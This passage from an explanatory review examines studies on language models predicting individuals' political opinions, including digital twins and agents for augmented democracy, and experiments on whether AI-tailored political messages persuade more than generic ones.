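Their 100 participants matched the US population in gender and 2020 presidential vote. They first answered four open questions about abortion, including whether it should be legal and what their opinions were based on, and then summarised their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements of different approaches to abortion from 0 to 6 and explained their ratings. This took a median of 26 minutes, and people wrote between 124 and 1,324 words. The prompt for predicting a rating included all of a participant's responses except that rating and its explanation.

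GPT-4o assigns a probability to each digit that could come next. Fish and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \sum_{r=0}^{6} r \cdot p(r)$$

If the model gives a 10% probability to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the prediction is 4.2. Predictions with decimals rarely tie, which helps when ranking people.

On the resulting 500 predictions, GPT-4o put 86.7% of all pairs of ratings in the right order. It was right for 83.3% of pairs in which two people rated the same statement and 87.4% of pairs in which one person rated two statements, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a message. It rarely made mistakes when the two true ratings were more than one step apart.

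The subject probably helped GPT-4o, because when an issue divides people into two camps, a program can do well just by telling the camps apart. Suppose 60 of 100 people want abortion to be legal and 40 want it banned. Everyone in the first camp rates a certain statement higher than everyone in the second, and half of the pairs within each camp have equal ratings. A program given only each person's camp will correctly order all 2,400 pairs of people from different camps, and will score 50% on the 1,275 pairs within a camp whose ratings differ. Its overall score is about 83%, the same as GPT-4o's.

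Real camps are less clear-cut, so a camp label would predict less accurately than this. But GPT-4o had each participant's direct answer on whether abortion should be legal, and much of its accuracy could come from that one answer.

Abortion is one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, and most adults have had years to form an opinion on it. Accuracy may be lower on subjects where the parties have no fixed positions, such as a city's bus routes, because people's answers to one question are less useful for predicting their answers to the next. An earlier version of the study was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, a question with no obvious party line. The statements it produced represented public opinion well, but this doesn't show how accurate the predictions for individuals were.

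Even for representing a group, the predictions helped only a little. Fish and colleagues used them to select five statements about abortion, then matched each of 100 new participants to one of the five. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements after reading everyone's answers, without predicting any ratings, the number was 78.

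### Fine-tuning on other people's choices

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) examines whether software agents could represent citizens on individual proposals, so that people would no longer have to accept or reject a party's whole programme.

Their data came from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It showed volunteers two proposals at a time from the programmes of the main candidates, Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right, and asked which they preferred. 267 people made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. There were 2,211 possible pairs and the average volunteer judged only about 33, so nearly all of each person's preferences were unknown.

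The researchers randomly split the volunteers in half and fine-tuned six language models on the choices of one half. A training example described a person, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree who lived in Rio de Janeiro, and gave his choice between two proposals, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising more state companies. Each example appeared twice, with the order of the proposals swapped, because models tend to favour an option based on its position. Without fine-tuning, the models always chose the first option. The researchers then tested the models on the other half, giving them only each person's description and the two proposals.

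LLaMA-2, the best of the six models, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo came next with 70.4%, and Mistral and Falcon scored just over 69%, so about 70% is a more typical result.

No model read anything that the volunteers had written. The descriptions consisted of demographic data and the political ideology that people had stated themselves.

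Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. They split the comparison by the volunteer's ideology and by whose programme a proposal came from, giving four combinations for each of the six models. The models beat the rule in 21 of these 24 cases. For example, when left-wing volunteers were choosing proposals from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The bundle rule can't make a prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time in those cases.

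Gudiño and colleagues correctly conclude that the models pick up preferences that go beyond party lines, but these may be the population's preferences rather than the individual's. The models had seen half of the volunteers' choices, so they could learn which proposals were popular, whereas the bundle rule ignores popularity. A program that always picks the more popular proposal would be a tougher comparison.

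Another of their results is consistent with this. Leaving out some of the demographic details made little difference when they used the models to estimate the preferences of all 267 volunteers as a group.

All six models predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of people with a college education more accurately than those of people without one. The gap remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so it wasn't caused by the sample having more liberals than conservatives. The models may have learned more about liberal and educated people from their original training text, or these volunteers' choices may have been more uniform. Some predictions also depended on the order of the two proposals, and in some cases the models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers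 swapped them.

Party is a better guide to the votes of politicians. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner and colleagues (2025) had language models predict each member's votes from a description of that member. The models reached an F1 score of 0.793 without fine-tuning, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Kreutner and colleagues found their results consistent with earlier research, in which national party had the most influence on a member's vote. They also point out that politicians probably appear in the models' training data, where most private citizens appear far less. The predictions leaned towards the centre-left. This differs from the error in Brazil, but it could also make a system less accurate for people on the right.

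In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which includes the Brazilian study, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) warns that a government could monitor, influence or control citizens through systems built to represent them. The thesis recommends that citizens keep control of the models and data behind their agents, and that designers collect as little personal data as possible, since a few demographic details can be enough to estimate what a group wants. It suggests modelling elected representatives from their public records instead if agents for individual citizens prove too hard to govern safely.

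However, an agent that knows only a few demographic details about Ruth can't represent her well. The information it would need to do so would also be useful to anyone who wanted to profile her.

### What the systems need to know about a person

| | Information about the person | Information from other people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | One short opinion on the question | Ratings from the training groups | 0.47 points less agreement when the opinion was missing |
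| Fish and colleagues | Long written answers and four explained ratings | None beyond GPT-4o's general training | 87.4% of pairs in the right order for the same person |
| Gudiño and colleagues | Demographic data and stated ideology | Choices by half of the volunteers | Up to 76.7% of choices correct |

The last two results both concern one person's preference between two texts, but they aren't directly comparable. The Brazilian volunteers had to choose even if they hardly cared, and such choices are hard to predict. Fish and colleagues left out pairs with equal ratings, which removes many of the hardest cases. The difference of about 11 points therefore doesn't measure how much it helps to read someone's own words.

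None of the three systems worked from text that people had written for some other purpose. A newer one comes closer. In a 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia dropped the questionnaire and the example ratings. Their system, PROSE, needs only some text from each person, such as a product review or comments in an online discussion. GPT-4o compares the text with a statement and gives two scores from 1 to 6. One estimates how far the person would agree, and the other how many of the person's specific points the statement includes. The researchers added the second score because language models tended to rate short, generic statements too favourably. They combine the two as follows:

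$$\text{score} = \text{agreement} - \frac{6 - \text{specificity}}{5}$$

A vague statement that scores 5 for agreement and 1 for specificity gets a final score of 4, while a detailed statement that scores 5 for agreement and 6 for specificity keeps its 5.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia checked the predictions against real votes from a discussion about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The discussion took place on Polis, a platform where people post comments and vote on those of others. For each of 51 users, the researchers drew five comments the user had voted for and five the user had voted against, and had GPT-4o score all ten based on the user's own writing. For 84% of the users, the comments they had voted for received a higher average score than the ones they had voted against.

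Averages over five comments are much easier to get right than single predictions, because errors partly cancel out. If the scores follow bell curves and all users are equally predictable, 84% on averages of five corresponds to only about 67% on a single pair of comments, far below the 87.4% in the abortion study. The gap could be because the Bowling Green users had not explained their views at length in a survey, or because city improvements are less partisan than abortion.

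Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also tried a second prompt, which had GPT-4o reason in steps. GPT-4o was again right for 84% of the 51 users, but not always the same ones. For eight users, it was right with one prompt and wrong with the other. The prompts also differed in whose votes were easy to predict, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the gaps they produced for each user. The researchers wanted two independent measures, so the low correlation suited their purpose, but it also means that a prediction about one particular person can depend on the wording of the prompt.

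Another approach is to get more out of a small number of ratings. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats each person's taste as a different mix of the same ingredients:

$$s_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, f_k(x)$$

Here $s_i(x)$ is person $i$'s predicted liking for text $x$, each $f_k(x)$ measures a feature of the text, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight the person gives that feature. In a political version, one feature might be protection for tenants and another the cost to taxpayers. The system learns one shared set of features from many people's preferences. For a new person it only has to estimate the weights, so it can adapt quickly. In the paper's experiments, the method either clearly outperformed the alternatives or matched them with a simpler design, depending on how much the people in the training data disagreed.

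A system can also ask people for the text it needs. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model talks with users about examples of a software agent's behaviour and helps them work out what they prefer. A second model then uses the conversation to predict how that user would judge new examples. In studies with 30 participants, its predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a version without the reflective conversation. The examples weren't political, but a chatbot could hold the same kind of conversation about rent or taxes.

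All of these systems that use a person's own words use what the person said about the issue being judged. Ruth's posts about her landlord would be suitable for predicting her response to a statement on rent limits. To predict her view of bus lanes or abortion, a model would have to work from her posts about an old truck, a food bank and a rent increase. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar task, guessing people's parties from everyday conversation, but the model had only two answers to choose from.

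## How much of this is knowledge of the individual?

A model could correctly predict Ruth's view of bus lanes from her posts about a truck and a food bank just by relying on what truck owners and churchgoers usually think. To find out how much it has learned about Ruth herself, researchers need to compare its predictions with those of a model given only basic facts, such as her age and education, and a model given no information about her.

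Digital twins are well suited to this test because they receive far more information about a person than most forum users ever post.

### What "85% as accurate" means

The best-known optimistic result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering subjects from their childhood to their views on society. A language model then read each person's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered questions from the General Social Survey as that person. In the 2024 version of the study, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

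The 85% figure is the twins' relative accuracy, which is their accuracy divided by people's consistency in repeating their own answers, so it doesn't mean that 85% of the predictions were correct.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over several weeks, then repeated 88 of them. People's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of about 82%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that digital twins built from these data had an accuracy of 72%. Dividing that by the 82% raises the figure to 88%.

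Some adjustment of this kind is reasonable, since no model can predict an answer that changes at random. But the division raises every score, including those of methods that use no information about the person. Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and their new figures make this easy to see:

| Source of the answer | Correct answers | Divided by people's consistency |
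|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer is already "75% as accurate" as the participants. It makes more sense to use that method as the baseline and measure how much of the remaining 20.2-point gap each twin closes. The twin built from demographics closes 1.1 points, about 5% of the gap. The twin built from the interview closes half, and the twin built from both the interview and survey answers closes two thirds.

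By this calculation, the twins captured a good deal about individuals from what people said about themselves. Park and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. The model reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers but only 62.2% with demographics.

A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's own consistency. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of their answers will match 82% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so its accuracy relative to the person's consistency will be 110%.

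Peng and colleagues also objected that the interview data were not public, so outsiders couldn't judge how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions. The revised study excludes survey questions that overlap substantially with the interview or with each other.

### Nineteen new studies

In a harder test of twins, Peng and colleagues invited the people who had answered the 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and political donations. GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and answered the new questions as that person. The researchers could then compare people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

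Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Even random answers therefore score well:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

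Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers about personality, reasoning and spending raised its accuracy by 0.002 over giving it demographics alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. If people answered these questions as consistently as those in the earlier survey, the model given no information about the person would have a relative accuracy of 90%.

Peng and colleagues attribute much of the twins' accuracy to stereotyping. The 14 demographic facts include party, political ideology and religious attendance, so they can produce a fairly detailed political stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of the demographics-only versions and by 0.252 from those of the real people. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

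That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Real answers contain random variation that no twin can match, and in the earlier survey, people's own answers differed by about 0.18 when they answered the same questions twice. Two predictions from the same model also tend to share its errors. But neither point explains why 500 answers added so little accuracy.

### Two kinds of correlation

The correlations in the table are lower than those in the 2024 version of the interview study, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two studies calculated them differently. The interview study correlated each person's predicted and real answers across many questions, while the Columbia study correlated the predicted and real answers to each question across many people.

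Suppose that Ruth and two other people, Omar and Helen, rate three proposals from 1 to 7. A model that has no information about any of them predicts the average rating for everyone:

| Proposal | Ruth | Omar | Helen | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the public library open | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Limit yearly rent increases | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Double parking fines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

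Across the three proposals, the predictions have a correlation of 0.93 with Ruth's ratings, 0.87 with Omar's and 1 with Helen's. These correlations are excellent, but they show only that people like libraries and dislike parking fines. The predictions for rent limits are the same for all three people, so they can't be used to identify Ruth as the strongest supporter.

As in the abortion study, deciding whom to contact depends on the comparison between people. Even for deciding which proposal to mention to Ruth, choosing a popular one would often work as well as using a profile of her.

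A correlation of 0.197 is a weak basis for choosing people. If predictions and real answers follow bell curves, the chance of putting two people in the right order is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. This gives 56% for the full twins and 55% for the demographics-only versions, against 50% for a coin toss. GPT-4o did far better in the abortion study, where it ordered 86.7% of all pairs of ratings correctly, but it had read each participant's views on abortion.

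Correlation ignores errors that are the same for everyone, so correlation and accuracy in the Columbia table can also change separately. For a question on how little control people felt they had, Peng and colleagues found that the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### Stereotypes and bias on political questions

After accounting for other features of the questions, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for the 12 outcomes they classed as political. These included opinions on policy and judgements of people who donate to both parties.

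The twins predicted answers to two questions on redistribution much more accurately. These asked whether the government should do everything possible to improve the living standards of poor Americans, and whether people would pay higher taxes to improve health care for everyone. The correlations were 0.62 and 0.61, enough to order about 71% of pairs of people correctly. Opinions on these subjects follow party and ideology closely in the United States, and the twins were given both, so much of this accuracy may come from political stereotypes.

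The twins also took extreme positions on redistribution more often than the real people did. Conservatives supported regulating fees and surcharges less than liberals did among both people and twins, but the twins exaggerated the liberals' support. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics also tied people's attitudes too tightly to their ideology. Adding the interview and survey answers removed about 60% of the excess.

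Some of the errors in the twins' opinions ran in a consistent direction, which Peng and colleagues describe as ideological bias. The twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for health care (3.61 against 3.27 on a five-point scale) and more in favour of regulating fees. They also trusted other people and technology more. But the bias wasn't simply left-wing, because the twins were slightly less likely to want the government to help the poor.

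Two of these errors could directly mislead a campaign. People rated advertising based on tracking across websites as a more serious violation of their privacy than their twins did (5.5 against 4.6), so a campaign that relied on twins would underestimate how much voters mind being profiled. The twins also underestimated party loyalty. Real participants thought better of someone who donated to their own party than of someone who donated to nobody, while the twins thought worse of the donor. The twins also admired people who gave to both parties to find common ground, but real participants were indifferent to them.

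A bias that all the twins share matters less for picking out supporters than for estimating how many there are. Errors that differ between groups are harder to correct. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Moderates were the hardest group to place with the Twitter classifiers, but the twins were scored on a measure that gives credit for near misses, which favours people whose real answers are close to the middle.

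### Better-matched data

One objection to the Columbia study is that it used the wrong data. The 500 questions include many about personality but very few about politics beyond party and ideology, so the answers may have been a poor basis for predicting responses in the new studies.

Peng and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same 500 answers and the real responses of up to 650 participants. Even with that advantage, the average correlation between the models' predictions and the remaining participants' real responses stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers seem to contain limited information about the new questions, regardless of the prediction method.

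*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used data that matched the questions more closely. The study took 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of households, and randomly set aside 183 of the survey's questions for testing. Three models received up to 766 other facts and answers about each person. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the Columbia average.

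Personal data also made a larger difference. In one comparison, using all of the data instead of none increased accuracy by about 10.8 points, versus 1.4 points in the Columbia study. The gain was largest on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong, which is where knowledge of the individual should help most.

However, only seven of the 183 test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others asked about work, housing, income or migration. A model that can infer a lot about someone's housing costs from the size of their home may not be able to infer their opinion of rent limits. The test and training questions also came from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects.

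Park and colleagues offer better evidence on opinions. On survey questions with ordered answers, their twins built from both interviews and survey data reached a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for people's own answers two weeks apart. The 0.64 is an estimated correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than the correlation between recorded answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the Columbia results. Still, it suggests that a model can learn a lot about someone's opinions from two hours of conversation and a long list of related answers.

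Few people give a campaign anything like that. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested material closer to Ruth's posts. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words per person on average, and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. For comparison, the models also filled it in without any posts.

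The users' posts didn't consistently improve the models' predictions. On openness to new experiences, for example, they reduced GPT-4's average error from 0.58 to 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter, so GPT-4 did well mainly on people who were as open as it tended to predict. In many other cases, the models' predictions for people with unusually high or low scores were too close to the middle. Giving the models more text didn't reliably reduce the errors.

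This test used old or small models and measured personality, not political views. People rarely describe themselves as conscientious in a post, but they do say what they think of a minimum wage. The experiment is still a useful warning about profiles based on everyday writing, because the models produced plausible profiles whether or not they had read anything by the person.

### Newer models

There is little evidence so far that better models will extract more from the same data. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did significantly better than GPT-4.1. In the interview study, relative accuracy rose only from 85% in the 2024 version to 87% with Claude Opus 5.5, although other details of the test may have changed too.

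In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well LLM simulations of individual people ("digital twins") predict group averages and how well they predict who differs from the average. They first reanalysed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data in which different groups saw different versions of a question. In one experiment, describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses changed people's preferences, and the twins reproduced this effect quite well. But within each group, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

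Many of those experiments tested reasoning, and facts about a person's life may do little to help predict how they reason. Wang and colleagues therefore added a political study in which Democrats and Republicans had estimated how negatively the other party saw them. They calculated correlations within each party, so that knowing which party someone supported would not improve a model's score.

GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.222 for individuals, compared with 0.190 for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and its error in predicting the gaps between the parties' views was almost 50% lower. The newer of two Qwen models also predicted these gaps better than the older one, but its correlation for individuals was slightly lower, at 0.187 compared with 0.195. In both pairs, the newer model improved much more at describing the parties than at telling their members apart.

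### When a stereotype is enough

A campaign might reasonably not care whether a model's predictions reflect knowledge of the individual. If opinion on an issue follows party lines, the campaign can find most of the people who agree with a message by assuming they hold their party's typical view. A two-hour interview with each person would add expense without changing many of the choices about whom to target. Even in the Columbia study, demographic facts alone produced almost three quarters of the full twins' correlation.

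Inferring people's views from their party works less well for a campaign that wants to win over people who disagree with their own party on an issue. A tenants' group looking for Republicans who favour rent limits can't find them with a model that classifies every Republican as opposed to rent limits.

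## Does knowing a person's views make a message more persuasive?

Suppose the tenants' group finds Ruth and knows she would welcome a limit on rent increases. It could send her the leaflet it sends to everyone, or have a model write one for her, perhaps about a landlord who raises the rent twice in a year.

Anyone deciding whether the second leaflet is worth writing can easily confuse two claims. One is that messages from language models change people's opinions. The other is that fitting a message to its reader adds to the change. An experiment that compares tailored messages with no message at all measures both at once:

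$$\text{effect of a tailored message} = \text{effect of a generic message} + \text{gain from tailoring}$$

If a generic message moves opinion by 6 points and a tailored one moves it by 7, this kind of experiment measures a 7-point effect, even though a campaign could get 6 of those points without knowing anything about the reader.

There is strong evidence that talking to a language model can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversations left people 9.4 points closer to the model's position than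 a control group that had no such conversation. This figure is a change in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### Tailored messages against generic ones

Testing the second claim requires a tailored message and a generic one from the same writer. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared the two with 8,587 people in the United States. Participants first answered questions about seven demographic attributes, such as age, occupation and religion, and about their party, ideology and political engagement. While they waited, GPT-4 wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four political positions. Depending on the group, GPT-4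 received no facts about the reader, one to nine correct facts, or one to nine incorrect ones. A control group read nothing.

| Points gained over the control group | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
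| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Generic messages did best on average, though their lead of 1.37 points over correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the generic messages were significantly better. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones only on digital privacy, and there the messages based on false facts about the reader did just as well, so accurate knowledge of the reader can't explain the lead. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 added only 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

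Accurate facts about a reader could make a message worse if they lead the model to write for a stereotype. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that this may have happened with GPT-4, so that a Democrat received a message suited to the most typical Democrat and found it off-putting. The digital twins similarly tied people's opinions too closely to their party. The best argument for a position may also be much the same for nearly everyone, leaving little for tailoring to improve. Readers also hardly noticed the tailoring. Those who received a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

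Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments with 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views on immigration in one experiment and on whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom in the other. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their age, religion, income, occupation, party and other details. Most of the approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring made no clear difference. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of 1.5 to 2 points, so a smaller gain from tailoring might have gone undetected.

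Argyle and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-4o, summarise the main argument of each message in one sentence. The full texts of the tailored and generic messages were distinguishable, but the summaries overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had tailored the presentation and barely changed the argument. This suited the researchers, who wanted to isolate the effect of tailoring from differences in argument quality. But a good canvasser who knew that a voter rented her home would probably choose a different argument for her, and an experiment that keeps the arguments the same provides little evidence about how well that would work.

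### What the reported gains were gains over

Several other experiments found an advantage for tailoring, but most of them didn't compare tailored messages with a generic one. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched advertisements to openness to experience, a personality trait that describes how much someone prefers new experiences to familiar ones. The researchers took ten real political advertisements from Facebook and used a program to score how strongly each would appeal to people high in openness. British participants rated how persuasive they found each advertisement on a five-point scale and then took a personality test. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the advertisement and the reader.

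Simchon and colleagues then had two language models rewrite the advertisements, once for open readers and once for less open ones. With GPT-3, the effect of a mismatch was about 0.01 points and was not quite statistically significant. With the version of ChatGPT available in February 2023, the effect was 0.03 points and significant.

These effects are small, but Simchon and colleagues argue that they could matter in an election. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match "persuades" an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. However, the simulation counts anyone who rates the advertisement above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale as persuaded, and someone can find an advertisement convincing without changing their opinion. The researchers defend the use of ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions.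 A correlation of that size makes ratings a useful first test, but a campaign can't use them to predict how many votes it would gain.

A more serious limitation is that participants never saw a generic version of the advertisements, only versions written for one personality type or the other. The results would look the same if matched advertisements were no more persuasive than a generic one and mismatched advertisements were less persuasive. The experiments therefore show that it's better to send people the matched version than the mismatched one, but they don't show whether a campaign should make two versions at all.

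Some of the same researchers later tested whether a warning would weaken the effect. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) report three studies in which a pop-up alerted people to advertisements aimed at their personality. The matched advertisements were still more persuasive than unmatched ones. The effect may be small, but it doesn't seem to depend on people being unaware of the targeting.

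Simchon and colleagues support their findings by citing Matz and colleagues (2024), who also found that ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when fitted to people's psychological traits. Many of the messages advertised consumer products, but some were political, such as appeals for climate action that stressed either fairness or loyalty. The research also relied heavily on people's own judgements of what persuaded them.

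Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged short debates in which participants faced either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about the participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than after a debate with a human. The corresponding increase in probability is smaller. If half of the participants would have moved towards a human opponent, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which corresponds to 64% of participants.

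The 81.2% also combines two differences, because it compares GPT-4 with the personal information to a human opponent without it. GPT-4 might argue better than most people even when it knows nothing about its opponent. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates what the information contributed, and that difference is much smaller.

Without a generic version for comparison, a study can mislead researchers as well as readers. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot adapted its answers to preferences that participants had given. After three experiments, an analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the chatbot's most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues added a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and found no significant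 difference between the groups. One possible explanation is that the people whose conversations became most personal were already easier to persuade, a problem that random assignment removes.

### Choosing a message instead of writing one

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found a gain that is harder to explain away. Tappin and colleagues used existing advertisements rather than writing new ones for particular readers. They first tested which advertisements worked best on which kinds of people, then used machine learning to pick one for each new participant. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, this method was about 70% more persuasive on average than the other strategies they tried. The advantage varied a good deal between the two policies studied, and it was smaller in a second experiment,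 in which the method chose which issue to raise.

Even so, David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". The two statements are compatible, because by microtargeting Rand meant the use of detailed profiles. According to MIT Sloan, choosing advertisements by a single attribute gave as much of an advantage as combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values. A campaign that already knows which party its voters support may therefore gain little by having a model read years of their forum posts.

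The method also used data on how people had reacted to each advertisement. In the experiments on tailored writing, GPT-4 had no such data and had to predict what would appeal to, say, a religious man of 61. A campaign could use a language model to write fifty versions of a leaflet at almost no cost, but it would still need to test them on people to learn which work on whom. Hackenburg and Margetts report that earlier research on persuasion often found that most groups respond best to the same version. If that happens with the leaflets, the testing will mainly identify a better leaflet for everybody.

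### People's own reasons, and longer conversations

Teeny and Matz argued that the GPT-4 experiment had used the wrong kind of information. They saw no reason to expect people to respond to a message tailored to their age or religion if neither matters much to them, and thought personality or moral values would be a better basis. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result doesn't rule out gains from tailoring with AI. They had tried only one model and one way of instructing it, and expected other experiments to find an advantage. In an interview with Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) published by their institute at Oxford, Hackenburg doubted that more intimate data would help much, but thought tailoring could work better in a conversation, where a model "has more room" to use the information.

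A year later, the three large UK experiments tested this idea with better information than demographics. Before the conversation, participants explained in their own words why they held their view on the issue. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added this explanation and the participant's initial rating to the model's instructions. In later experiments they also used nine other facts, including the participant's party, ideology and how important the issue was to them. They fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information, and also used it to train a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

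Tailoring conversations using personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) compared with the same kinds of conversation without it. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. With so many participants, it is fairly clear that the gain is real but small, about a twentieth of the average effect of 9.4 points. The earlier GPT-4 experiments were too small to detect a gain of this size, so their results don't contradict it.

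Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much other changes added:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Replacing a 200-word message with a conversation | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

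Telling a chatbot to use more facts, which requires knowing nothing about Ruth, could thus gain a campaign about five times as much as giving the chatbot a profile of her. The extra facts are often false, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under their other instructions. The false claims don't appear to have made it more persuasive, since telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing. The models seem to persuade by producing many relevant claims, and to make more mistakes as they do so.

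People's own reasons may have added so little partly because models without a profile could get much of the same information from the first few replies. Someone discussing rent limits with a chatbot, for example, will usually say what they think of them and why. If that is the explanation, the 0.43 points are the gain from having the information in advance. Knowing someone's reasons might help more with a leaflet, because the reader can't reply, but the 0.43 figure covers only conversations and doesn't test this.

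Argyle and colleagues found six-turn conversations no more persuasive than a single message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive. The two teams used different models, issues and instructions, any of which could explain the difference. Even where conversation had a large advantage, personal information contributed very little to it.

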